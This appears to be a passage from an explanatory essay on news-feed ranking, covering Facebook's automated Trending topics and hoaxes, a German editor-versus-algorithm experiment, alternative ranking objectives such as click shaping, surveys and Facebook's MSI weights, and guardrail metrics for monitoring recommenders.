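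Facebook nevertheless promised Thune that it would stop using its lists of news outlets to judge topics. It would also drop a rule that let reviewers set a topic aside because it came from an unreliable website, since the rule gave them more discretion than the company had intended. Facebook therefore decided to give up one of its defences against hoaxes three months before it dismissed the editors.

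On 26 August, Facebook announced in *Search FYI* that Trending would become more automated. Summarising topics by hand made it hard to cover more subjects and countries, and Facebook said it had always hoped to automate the work. It was doing so sooner because of the "feedback" it had received that year. Quartz reported that 15 to 18 contract editors learned at four o'clock that they had lost their jobs and had to leave the building by five. Nieman Lab (2016) put the number of editors at 26.

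Engineers took over the reviewing and followed a much looser rule, according to *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald. Editors had been told to verify each topic independently, for instance by checking other news sources. They could also reject the article the software had picked to represent a topic if it was biased, irrelevant or clickbait. The engineers had to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts, and they didn't check the articles themselves.

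### A hoax and a sandwich

On the following Monday, people who hovered over Megyn Kelly's name on the list saw a false headline claiming that Fox News had thrown the presenter out for backing Hillary Clinton. Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, another Washington Post reprint, reports that a site called Ending the Fed had copied the story from a second site, which had taken it from a third. The third site's only source was a *Vanity Fair* article about Fox's efforts to keep Kelly. All three sites had published the same invented story, and copies like these can satisfy a rule that requires three articles from any source, even when there is no independent reporting.

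People as well as software put the hoax on the list. In a statement to CBS News quoted by The Washington Times (2016), Facebook's vice president of global operations, Justin Osofsky, said the review team had accepted the topic "thinking it was a real-world topic". The team later reviewed it again, decided it was a hoax and removed it. By then the article had been Facebook's top story about Kelly for several hours.

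Another topic that weekend, "McChicken", led to stories about a video of a man performing a sex act with a McDonald's sandwich, as Griffin (2016), in *Facebook trending topics news editors fired*, and other journalists reported. An editor could have rejected the topic in seconds as unsuitable for a news list, even though nobody claimed that the video was fake.

The items that caused trouble had different faults, and a remedy for one would have missed others:

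| Topic or item | What was wrong | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Megyn Kelly's dismissal | It was false | Checking the claim |
| A SportsPickle story about the Buffalo Bills | It was satire | Recognising the publisher |
| McChicken | It was lewd | Judging whether it suited the list |
| Links to the iTunes shop | They weren't news | Asking what had happened |

Counting mentions contributed to all of these, because a post mocking a story adds as much to the count as a post by someone who believes it. The count may have been accurate, since many people were sharing the Kelly story. The mistake was to treat a surge of posts as a sign that something newsworthy had happened. A place on the list could also draw attention to a story and so increase its mentions. Griffin reports that people shared the Kelly story even more after it reached the top.

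### How much the editors had prevented

The Washington Post followed Facebook's Trending on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September 2016. It found five stories that were indisputably fake and three that were profoundly inaccurate, or about one every two working days. They included a tabloid article claiming that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a "controlled demolition". Facebook temporarily removed the whole topic in response, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's news algorithm promotes 9/11 'truther' article*.

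The newspaper had made no such count while the editors were there, and journalists had more reason to look for errors after the Kelly hoax. Eight bad stories in about three weeks may therefore have been a large increase or a small one. Facebook's account of the review gives a better idea of what the editors kept out. By that account, they rejected up to half of the software's suggestions, though mostly for being meaningless or repetitive rather than false. A Facebook product called Signal showed the topics before and after approval, and the Post described the unapproved list as an indecipherable mass of place names, sports teams and conspiracies.

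The case is also poor evidence about editors, because Facebook changed the staff and the rules together. People remained in the process throughout, but after August Facebook told them to confirm that a topic had enough coverage. The Kelly hoax had enough articles, so experienced editors following that rule would have had to accept it too. Engineers told to check each claim might have caught it.

In January 2017 Facebook stopped personalising the list and showed everyone in a region the same topics. Facebook's *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (2017) explains that this was meant to keep people from missing important ones. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018 because, according to Hardiman's *Removing Trending From Facebook* (2018), people found it less and less useful and it supplied under 1.5 per cent of clicks to news publishers. It was still available in only five countries, even though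 Facebook had given worldwide expansion as a reason for automating it. The CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) suggests that the controversies also played a part, but nobody has shown that the errors of 2016 drove users away.

### MSN's wrong photograph

Microsoft made a similar change at MSN, its news portal, in 2020. It ended the contracts of dozens of journalists who had selected and edited stories from other publishers, and relied more on software. That June, the Guardian reported that MSN had illustrated an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, her bandmate in Little Mix. Both women are of mixed race, so confusing them was especially offensive in an article about racism.

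The software had matched a picture to the wrong person, a mistake a system can make whatever it maximises. Visitors who didn't know the band could have clicked on the article at the usual rate, so clicks might not have revealed the error. MSN's case supports having someone check the page, but it isn't evidence that ranking by clicks promotes sensational stories.

MSN later made other kinds of errors. In 2023 it carried an outside publisher's garbled obituary that called the basketball player Brandon Hunter "useless at 42". That year its travel pages also recommended the Ottawa Food Bank, a charity, as a tourist attraction. Microsoft blamed human error for the travel guide and said that people had reviewed it. If so, human review failed to prevent this error too.

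### One place on a German homepage

The best comparison of an editor with an algorithm is an experiment at a large German news site, which Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) describe in *The Editor and the Algorithm*. The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018 and covered about 155 million visits. The site has more than 20 million visitors a month and no paywall, and it earns most of its money from advertising.

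The site randomly chose which of two homepages to show at each visit, so the researchers could compare the same reader's behaviour on both. On one, an editor had ordered all of the roughly 80 articles. On the other, the editor still chose the first three, but an algorithm could move any article from further down into fourth place. The typical article it chose rose ten places.

The algorithm followed a method developed for Google News. It sorted articles into several hundred narrow categories and estimated each reader's interest in a category from two things, what everybody was reading at the time and what this reader had clicked on before. In simplified form,

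score = category's share of current clicks × (n × r + G)/(n + G)

where n is the number of the reader's past clicks and r is how strongly this reader favours the category compared with other people. G is a fixed number that controls how much evidence the algorithm needs before it departs from the general trend.

As an invented example, suppose that sport gets 20 per cent of everyone's clicks, that G is 10, and that one reader chooses sport three times as often as others do. On the reader's first visit, n is zero and the fraction equals 1, so the score for sport is 0.20, the same as for any new reader, because the algorithm can only rely on everyone's clicks. After 5 clicks the score is 0.33, and after 90 it is 0.56.

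### Who won the clicks

For readers who visited more than once, the algorithm's choice for fourth place got about 4 per cent more clicks than the editor's, or roughly one extra click per 1,000 visits. Fourth place received only about 3 per cent of all clicks on the site, so the gain added about 0.1 per cent to the site's total clicks.

Across all visits in the experiment, however, the algorithm got 1.1 per cent fewer clicks than the editor. The 4 per cent figure comes from comparing the same reader's clicks under the algorithm and under the editor. That leaves out people who visited only once, and the algorithm did badly with newcomers. Claussen and colleagues prefer the comparison within readers because it shows what personal data can add. But the overall result also matters to a publisher deciding whether to give the algorithm fourth place for every visitor.

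The editor did better with readers who had made up to about three earlier visits, and the algorithm did better from around five. For readers with 50 earlier visits, the algorithm's choices got 18.5 per cent more clicks than the editor's, and further visits added little. The algorithm also did better with people whose tastes were close to the average, because what others read was a good guide to what they wanted.

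The algorithm did less well against the editor when news was surprising. On the 20 per cent of days when interest in some subject was unusually high, it got about 3 per cent fewer clicks than the editor. It did worst with sport on days when German athletes won gold medals at the 2018 Winter Olympics. After political surprises, such as developments in the talks to form a government, its politics articles still got more clicks than the editor's, but by a smaller margin than usual. The algorithm updated its estimate of each reader's interests only once a day, which may have made it slow to respond. An editor can judge that people will want to read about a minister's resignation without waiting for clicks.

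More experienced editors also did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones, according to *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation* (Kizielewicz, 2023), a summary issued by Carnegie Mellon University. The final version of the study, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), estimates that the best combination of editors and the algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13 per cent. Editors would choose for new readers and on days of unusual news, and the algorithm would choose otherwise. The researchers calculated the 13 per cent figure from their results and did not measure it in a combined system.

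### Six days with a fault

A programming error accidentally tested the site's monitoring in the first week of January 2018. The code that loaded readers' recent clicks had the year 2017 written into it, so the algorithm received no new clicks from 1 January. The articles it chose then got 11 per cent fewer clicks than the editor's, and they did worse each day. Nobody noticed for six days, although staff told the researchers that the site watched its traffic figures closely.

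The fault would have been almost invisible in those totals. It affected half of the visits and fourth place on the homepage, which received 3 per cent of the clicks, so an 11 per cent loss there lowered the site's total by less than 0.2 per cent. People were looking at data, but apparently not at the figure that had changed. Comparing clicks on fourth place between the two versions of the homepage would have revealed the fault much sooner.

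### Narrower reading

The algorithm also reduced the variety of what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. They squared the share of a reader's clicks that went to each subject, then added the results. Someone who divides their clicks equally between politics and sport scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. A 70 to 30 split scores 0.58, and someone who reads only one subject scores 1.

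The index was about 6 per cent higher for clicks on fourth place when the algorithm made the choice. The effect grew as people returned and the algorithm learned more about them, and it was larger for those who had read narrowly before the experiment. Claussen and colleagues see this as a possible harm to society, because people may miss news that would help them make political decisions. But the index does not measure quality, so a reader who gives up celebrity news for politics scores as less diverse if politics was already their main subject.

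### Whether the editors protected quality

Peukert and colleagues measured success by clicks throughout, so their results can't show whether editors kept bad articles away from readers. By that measure, Yahoo's decision to show everyone the Afghanistan speech would have counted as a mistake. The researchers did not rate the articles for accuracy or sensationalism, or ask readers whether they were glad to have read them.

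The editors in this experiment were also pursuing clicks to some extent. On the homepage, they largely favoured the categories that attracted the most page views, which Claussen and colleagues take as a sign that the editor and the algorithm served similar aims. The algorithm had little opportunity to do harm, because journalists had written every article, and editors had picked all of them for the homepage and kept control of the top three places. It estimated interest by category, so it could not directly detect when a lurid headline attracted more clicks than a sober one on the same subject. A recommender that scores individual headlines from a much larger pool could behave quite differently.

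Claussen and colleagues calculate that automating the whole page might bring the site another $18,270 a month in advertising, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist's salary. Their estimate assumes that the gain of nearly 4 per cent in the fourth position would hold everywhere on the page, including at the top, where the editor's judgement about breaking news matters most. It also doesn't account for readers who might leave if the page got worse.

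The German results give good reason to expect that an algorithm choosing from a pool of articles selected by editors can get a few more clicks from regular readers, and that editors will still do better with new readers and unexpected news. Facebook's experience is more relevant to an open pool, where a surge of posts can put a hoax or an obscene video on a news list if reviewers check only that enough people are discussing it. We can't tell from that experience how many such items the previous editors would have let through. Facebook could have found out that autumn by keeping the old team and its rules for a random half of users, and having people count the false and lewd topics on both lists without knowing which was which.

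## Changing what the algorithm maximises

A publisher that dislikes what click ranking promotes can keep the software and change the quantity it maximises. YouTube did this in 2012, when it began to count viewing time as well as clicks, and other companies have since tried surveys, quality scores and approval across political groups. Some of these changes kept more users in the long run, but each new objective is still a proxy, and each fails differently. The best-documented failure is Facebook's 2018 change.

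### Adding up several kinds of behaviour

The simplest change is to rank by a weighted sum of several predictions, as LinkedIn and X do:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight, which can be negative. In 2022 Facebook tested adding a term for the probability that a user would dislike a post, learned partly from clicks on the "X" in the post's corner. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent, and "viral inflammatory content" became 8 to 10 per cent less common. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues collected these figures in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

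Logs don't record how many clicks a comment is worth, so somebody has to choose the weights. LinkedIn's engineers have used a "click weight" to balance articles and job adverts, which people mostly just click on, against posts that start conversations, according to KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking*. A company could look for the weights that keep the most users, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to do this. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous. Using old data would be easier, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that distort the estimates.

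Users could also supply the weights. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that surveys people about their values and reorders the posts in their Twitter feeds to match. The posts come from each person's engagement-ranked feed, so the system can't bring back what that ranking left out.

### Click shaping

Yahoo's researchers considered weighting each click on the homepage by its value to the company, in revenue or reading time. Agarwal (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, a lecture on the Yahoo front page, compared an article with a click-through rate of 5 per cent and a value of 5 units per click with another at 4.9 per cent and 10 units. Showing the second article loses one click in every 1,000 visits, but nearly doubles the value of 100 visits, from 25 units to 49.

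Agarwal and colleagues called this kind of trade "click shaping". *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives* (2011) treats it as constrained optimisation, which means maximising one quantity while keeping others above set limits. For user groups of equal size, a simple version is

maximise Σ xᵢⱼpᵢⱼ

subject to Σ xᵢⱼpᵢⱼdᵢⱼ ≥ F

Here xᵢⱼ is the share of group i's impressions that go to article j, pᵢⱼ is that group's CTR for the article, and dᵢⱼ is the time its members spend reading after a click. F is the floor, the least total reading time the publisher will accept. Each group's shares must add up to one. In Agarwal's lecture, the software solves the problem every ten minutes and uses the answer for the next ten.

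A floor of this kind is a guardrail metric, a measure that must stay within a set limit while another is maximised. Clicks can also be a guardrail. Agarwal and Chen (2016), in *Multiobjective Optimization*, give the example of maximising revenue while keeping at least 95 per cent of the achievable clicks and 90 per cent of the achievable reading time. They let the publisher set the percentages according to its goals.

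### What a floor costs

The sensational and sober items from the earlier invented example show the price of a floor. Per 1,000 impressions, the sensational item gets 60 clicks and 18 satisfied reads, and the sober one gets 40 clicks and 32 satisfied reads. If the sensational item receives a share x of the impressions, then

clicks = 40 + 20x

satisfied reads = 32 − 14x

With no floor, x is 1. If the publisher demands at least 25 satisfied reads, x can be at most 0.5.

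| Floor on satisfied reads | Sensational item's share | Clicks | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| 25 | 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 28 | 29% | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| 32 | 0% | 40 | 20 |

Each extra satisfied read means giving up 20/14, or about 1.43, clicks. This ratio also shows why a floor on satisfied reads can be easier to manage than a weight. Suppose the publisher instead ranks by clicks plus w times satisfied reads. The sensational item gets every impression at w = 1.4, and the sober item gets every impression at w = 1.5. No weight will reliably produce the half-and-half page that the floor produces directly.

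Real readers differ, so the software can lose fewer clicks by showing the sober item to the people most likely to click on it and like it. *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (2012) reports that choosing items for each person significantly outperformed choosing them for groups.

### How LinkedIn's software met its quota

Personalisation also gives the software more ways to meet a required minimum without serving its purpose. In March 2014 LinkedIn tested constrained ranking on a homepage panel that showed each visitor one of five promotional boxes, such as an invitation to import an address book. Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues maximised clicks while requiring each box to be shown a minimum number of times (*Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance*).

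Total clicks rose by 54.8 per cent compared with the old hand-written rules. But the click-through rate of one important box, which was supposed to get about half of all impressions, fell by 13 per cent. The software had met this minimum mainly by showing the box to people who seldom clicked on anything, while showing active users a more popular box. A second version, tested at the same time on other users, also set minimums for clicks and removed the impression minimums for two popular boxes. It showed the important box to more of the active users, and total clicks rose by 63.4 per cent.

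A newspaper that reserved a tenth of its impressions for foreign news could have the same problem if the software gave those impressions to people who never read foreign news. Floors can also fail because of miscalculation. Clicks on another LinkedIn box fell by 61 per cent despite its floor, because the box often had nothing to display and the calculation hadn't allowed for that.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. Cunningham and colleagues cite a YouTube study that tried to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 per cent of users most exposed to it, rather than across all users. A publisher could similarly set a minimum level of satisfaction for its worst-served readers, but it would need data beyond its click log, which doesn't record whether readers were satisfied.

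### Reading time

The most convenient substitute is time. The software multiplies the chance of a click by the time a reader is expected to stay:

expected reading time = p(click) × expected seconds after a click

Suppose 6% of readers shown a sensational item click on it and leave after 15 seconds, while 4% of those shown a sober item click and stay for 90. An algorithm that maximises expected reading time per impression scores the items at 0.06 × 15 = 0.9 seconds and 0.04 × 90 = 3.6 seconds, so it ranks the sober one higher. YouTube reported that its 2012 switch from clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time reduced clicks at first but increased retention in the long run. The evidence comes from the company itself, but YouTube had little reason to invent the short-term loss.

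Reading time undervalues good articles that are short. A slideshow of celebrity homes with a 5 per cent CTR and a three-minute visit scores 9 seconds, well ahead of the sober report, while a useful weather warning that takes ten seconds to read scores below both. Longer visits can also leave people worse off, as in the model of the moreish feed. Reading time penalises headlines that disappoint people quickly, but it does little against trivial material that holds their attention.

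### Training on survey answers

A publisher can survey users about individual items, as five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already did. The platforms question a small sample of users, train a model to predict the answers, and use the predictions for all users. These predictions count towards an item's score in the same way as a predicted click.

One platform said its predictions of users' satisfaction typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with their actual answers, which is weak but still useful for ranking. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the item with the highest predicted satisfaction out of 1,000 will be on average 0.2 × 3.24, or 0.65, standard deviations more satisfying than a typical item. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time reduced views of misinformation by 12 per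 cent.

The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They mostly give fours and fives on five-point scales, so YouTube introduced a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". The Twitter audit also found that readers may use their answers to keep out posts from the other political side.

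*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asked viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers could answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appeared on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of the people who saw it responded. This produced less than one answer per 10,000 views, so in ordinary training the data on clicks and watch time would have far outweighed the answers.

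The Kuaishou engineers therefore added a separate branch to the ranking model that learns only from the survey. It takes pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other, and adjusts its scores to reduce

survey loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the better and worse videos. If the better video scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the scores more strongly. The full model minimises

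total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The λs are weights. The alignment loss is adapted from a method for training language models on human preferences. It compares the main ranker's scores with the survey branch's on the same pair, and falls as the main ranker's margin in favour of the satisfying video grows relative to the survey branch's margin. Only the main ranker's scores determine what people see.

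In a seven-day live test in two parts of Kuaishou's app, the satisfaction measure rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent and the dissatisfaction measure fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both, so asking people didn't reduce engagement.

The gains are small, and a week is too short to know whether they last. The question also appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away in disgust after two seconds are never asked. The engineers report that satisfied viewers also watched and interacted more than usual, which they offer as evidence that the survey is valid. This is somewhat reassuring, but answers that matched behaviour perfectly would add no new information.

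*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tries to correct bias in such satisfaction labels and reports further significant gains over the Kuaishou model in another seven-day test. Its "user satisfaction metrics" are retention, time spent, video views and actions such as likes and comments. All of these except retention are the engagement measures that surveys were meant to improve on.

### Quality and clickbait classifiers

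A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. A simple way to use one is to reduce an item's score in proportion to the probability q that it is clickbait:

score = p(click) × (1 − kq)

The constant k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the sensational item's 6 per cent CTR becomes a score of 3.6, so it ranks below a sober item with a 4 per cent CTR and no penalty.

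Two long experiments suggest that such penalties reduce use at first but increase it later. YouTube reduced the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse and removed many quality terms for a random group of users. The terms for clickbait and for pages stuffed with adverts had the largest effects. After a month the users in this group were more active than others, with about 0.4 per cent more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

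Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After a test that short, YouTube would probably have dropped its penalty and Facebook might have dropped its clickbait filter. The Facebook experiment removed several terms together, so it doesn't show how much of the later decline clickbait caused. But it is strong evidence that short tests can favour low-quality content, which is a reason to be cautious about Kuaishou's seven-day results.

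Classifiers fail when publishers learn to evade them. If the publisher of the sensational item rewrites the headline until q falls to 0.5, and the CTR stays at 6 per cent, the score rises to 4.5 and the item ranks first again. Even without evasion, a ranker tends to promote the classifier's mistakes, because an item that is both very clickable and wrongly cleared will outrank most items that are not sensational. Workshop participants reported that quality scores and predicted engagement were often negatively correlated, which makes such mistakes more harmful.

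### Approval across opposed groups

Some systems look at who approves of an item as well as how many people do. "Bridging" ranking favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree. One simple formula is

score = the lower of (approval in group A, approval in group B)

An algorithm can score each post by its approval rate in whichever political party likes it less. A post that 90 per cent of one party and 10 per cent of the other approve of scores 10, while one with 50 per cent approval in both scores 50. Twitter used a more elaborate version to choose the notes that users attach to misleading tweets, and its researchers found that notes with support from diverse users were rated more helpful. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 also found that those which people of different politics had engaged with were of higher quality.

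Stray and colleagues tested five rankings on whole feeds, one of which used a language model to predict what both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. That ranking had no significant effect on polarisation by itself, and it was the only one of the five that reduced time spent on X.

Ranking stories by cross-group approval addresses partisan hostility, but a homepage may have a different problem. If a photo gallery of a royal wedding has 60 per cent approval in both parties, and a report on a court ruling has 80 per cent in one and 40 per cent in the other, the formula ranks the gallery first. An editor who adopted the formula to get rid of celebrity gossip could end up with more of it.

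### Scoring against a written standard

Language models can apply standards that would once have needed thousands of labelled examples. A publisher might write that a headline must not promise more than the article delivers, have a model score every article from 0 to 1 on that rule, and use

score = p(click) + w × compliance

Adding a rule then means writing a new paragraph of instructions, which is much quicker than collecting new labels. A dashboard can show the same scores.

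Participants in the 2024 workshop could only speculate about this. Within a year, Stray and colleagues were running language-model classifiers on live feeds. Their ranking that promoted compassionate, well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage used

score = average of constructive traits − average of hostile traits

It lowered the polarisation index by 0.042 standard deviations. Promoting the constructive traits alone had no significant effect, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

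The effect is small, and the experiment measured hostility and political attitudes rather than sensational news. A written standard also covers only what its author thought of, so a rule against exaggerated headlines would miss a fair headline beside a misleading photograph. If traffic depends on the score, publishers have a reason to write whatever scores well, much as The Verge once wrote stories about fish because Yahoo favoured them.

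### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) promised more posts that would "spark conversations". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

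Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares all declined during 2017. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

The company gave points to each kind of interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
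|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, including "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Other multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017.

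The weights had some basis, since participants in the 2024 workshop generally thought that actions which take effort, such as long comments, are better evidence than likes of whether a person will keep using a site. But an angry comment takes as much effort as a kind one. A BuzzFeed post headed "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have carried as much weight as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

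The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that the number of people using the site each day had mostly risen.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned Facebook by email that autumn that divisive posts, junk science and gross images were doing well while other work struggled. In April 2019, Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violence were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, which reproduces part of the Post's article, reports that they also confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting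 angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. The link between angry reactions and misinformation is a correlation, and people may be angry at posts they recognise as false. The effect on ordinary users is also unclear. Repeated surveys in summer 2018 found that many thought their feeds had got worse, but in a comparison of the two rankings, 0.5 per cent more people reported the highest level of satisfaction under the new one. Another comparison, with 100,000 people, found no difference in well-being. The new ranking could have made politics nastier without making the average user less happy, since most people's feeds contain much besides politics.

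### What Facebook changed

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of posts, focused on a part of the ranking formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this boost for posts about health and civic affairs cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

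When the team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but didn't want to launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov. The MSI metric had helped to cause the problem that the change was meant to fix.

Facebook eventually changed the weights. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that by September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022) recounts that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the company cut "angry" to zero. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the decrease followed the removal of the reward. In 2021 Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

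Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the feed's ranking, told the Journal that any optimisation will be "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that the integrity team existed to find and limit such cases. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that divisions in America had been growing for decades. Stone's point is fair, but Facebook's own staff had made a narrower claim, that the formula was rewarding outrage on Facebook.

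### Could a good enough objective replace monitoring?

One could reply that Facebook just chose a bad formula, and that a better one would have needed no human monitoring. In principle this must be right, because if an objective included everything a publisher cares about, correctly weighted, raising it could never make the page worse by the publisher's standards.

It is hard to know whether an objective is that good. MSI looked successful while complaints increased, and Facebook learned what was wrong from surveys, staff research and an email, none of which were part of the score. Two companies could see the benefit of the clickbait penalties only because they kept comparison groups for months or years. Stray and colleagues designed their rankings to do good, but two of them worsened people's experience of the platforms, which the researchers found only because they had measured ten different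 outcomes. They advise anyone who adopts such a ranking to monitor it for unintended harm.

A good objective can reduce how much monitoring a page needs. Return visits, reading time, survey answers and the share of impressions going to known clickbait can all be counted across millions of visits. A limit on any of these measures applies at all hours, and staff can check occasionally that the measure still tracks what it did originally.

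Other standards change with the news. A cheerful feature on cheap flights to Lisbon is suitable for a homepage in the morning but callous by the afternoon if a plane has crashed there. A classifier trained on last month's labels will give the article the same score, because its text hasn't changed. Clicks may even rise, because more people are looking for news of Lisbon.

There are also rules that nobody thinks to write down until something breaks them. MSN's editors would hardly have needed to be told not to illustrate an article about racism with a picture of the wrong singer. A satisfaction floor wouldn't have helped either, because if such a mistake offended 1,000 readers out of a million, average satisfaction would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, a drop easily lost in daily variation.

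Language models narrow this gap. A model that reads the day's headlines along with the homepage might well flag the Lisbon feature without a specific rule, and could do so faster than a busy editor. But the publisher would then be monitoring the page by machine, and would still have to decide who acts on the warning.

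## Building a dashboard that measures what clicks miss

A person or machine monitoring the page needs figures that can get worse while clicks improve. The usual A/B test of a new ranking doesn't provide them, because engineers compare only the CTRs of the old and new versions and keep the one with the higher CTR. The table shows the results such a test would give for the sensational and sober items in the earlier example if the new ranking raised the sensational item's share of impressions from 30 to 60 per cent.

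| Per 1,000 impressions | Old ranking | New ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 46 | 52 | +13% |
| Satisfied readers | 27.8 | 23.6 | −15% |
| Disappointed readers | 18.2 | 28.4 | +56% |

An engineer who looks only at clicks would report this proxy-objective failure as a 13 per cent improvement, although fewer readers got an article they were glad to open.

A dashboard can catch the failure only if some of its measures play no part in the ranking. A ranker tends to promote items whose predicted satisfaction is too high, so the average prediction can rise while readers are no more satisfied than before. Fresh survey answers from a random sample of readers don't have this flaw.

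### Guardrails in a launch decision

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule, which sets in advance which metrics can stop a change. At least one success metric must improve, and no guardrail metric may fall by more than a set margin. Spotify also checks whether any of these metrics, or others such as the share of users whose app crashed, got significantly worse. It checks the test itself too, for instance by confirming that the random split produced groups of the expected sizes. In one example, the goal is to increase minutes of music listening, and podcast minutes are a guardrail so that music doesn't grow at the expense of podcasts.

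A change passes the guardrail test only if there is good evidence that it does not cause unacceptable harm. For example, a publisher might accept a fall of at most 1 percentage point in the share of readers who are satisfied. Suppose a test estimates a fall of 0.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 1.0. An ordinary test would find no significant harm, but the change fails the guardrail test because a fall of more than 1 point is still plausible.

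Each added guardrail makes a test more likely to reject a harmless change. If five independent guardrails each have an 80 per cent chance of passing a harmless change, all five will pass it only 33 per cent of the time. Raising each chance to 96 per cent brings the combined chance back to about 80 per cent, but this requires a larger test. A publisher therefore does better with a few guardrails on important metrics than with one for every metric it records.

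### Six things to measure

| Measure | What it can detect | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sensational and off-brand content | Impressions moving to material that breaks the publisher's standards | A day with automated labelling, a week or more by hand | Faults the standard doesn't mention, and very rare items |
| Concentration by source and topic | One publisher or subject taking over the page | Hours | Lurid headlines spread across many sources |
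| Quick returns after a click | Headlines that disappoint at once | Hours | Trivial articles that hold attention |
| Complaints and hides | Faults that make people angry enough to act | Hours to days | Annoyance that readers keep to themselves |
| Surveyed satisfaction | Regret that leaves no trace in the click log | Days to weeks | Small changes, and people who don't answer |
| Return visits in a held-out group | Readers losing trust in the page | Months | Which items did the damage |

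Concentration is the easiest of these to measure, because software can count it without judging any article. A topic count at Yahoo might have shown that the algorithm favoured articles about fish before The Verge worked it out. The results depend on whether the dashboard counts viewers or impressions. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* lists the 20 domains, links, Pages and posts that reached the most people in the United States each quarter. A site that appears 20 times in each of 100 people's feeds would rank far below one that appears once in 1,000 people's feeds, despite having twice as many impressions. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) counted impressions in the feeds of 1,315 volunteers and found that many sensationalist sites appeared more often than mainstream news.

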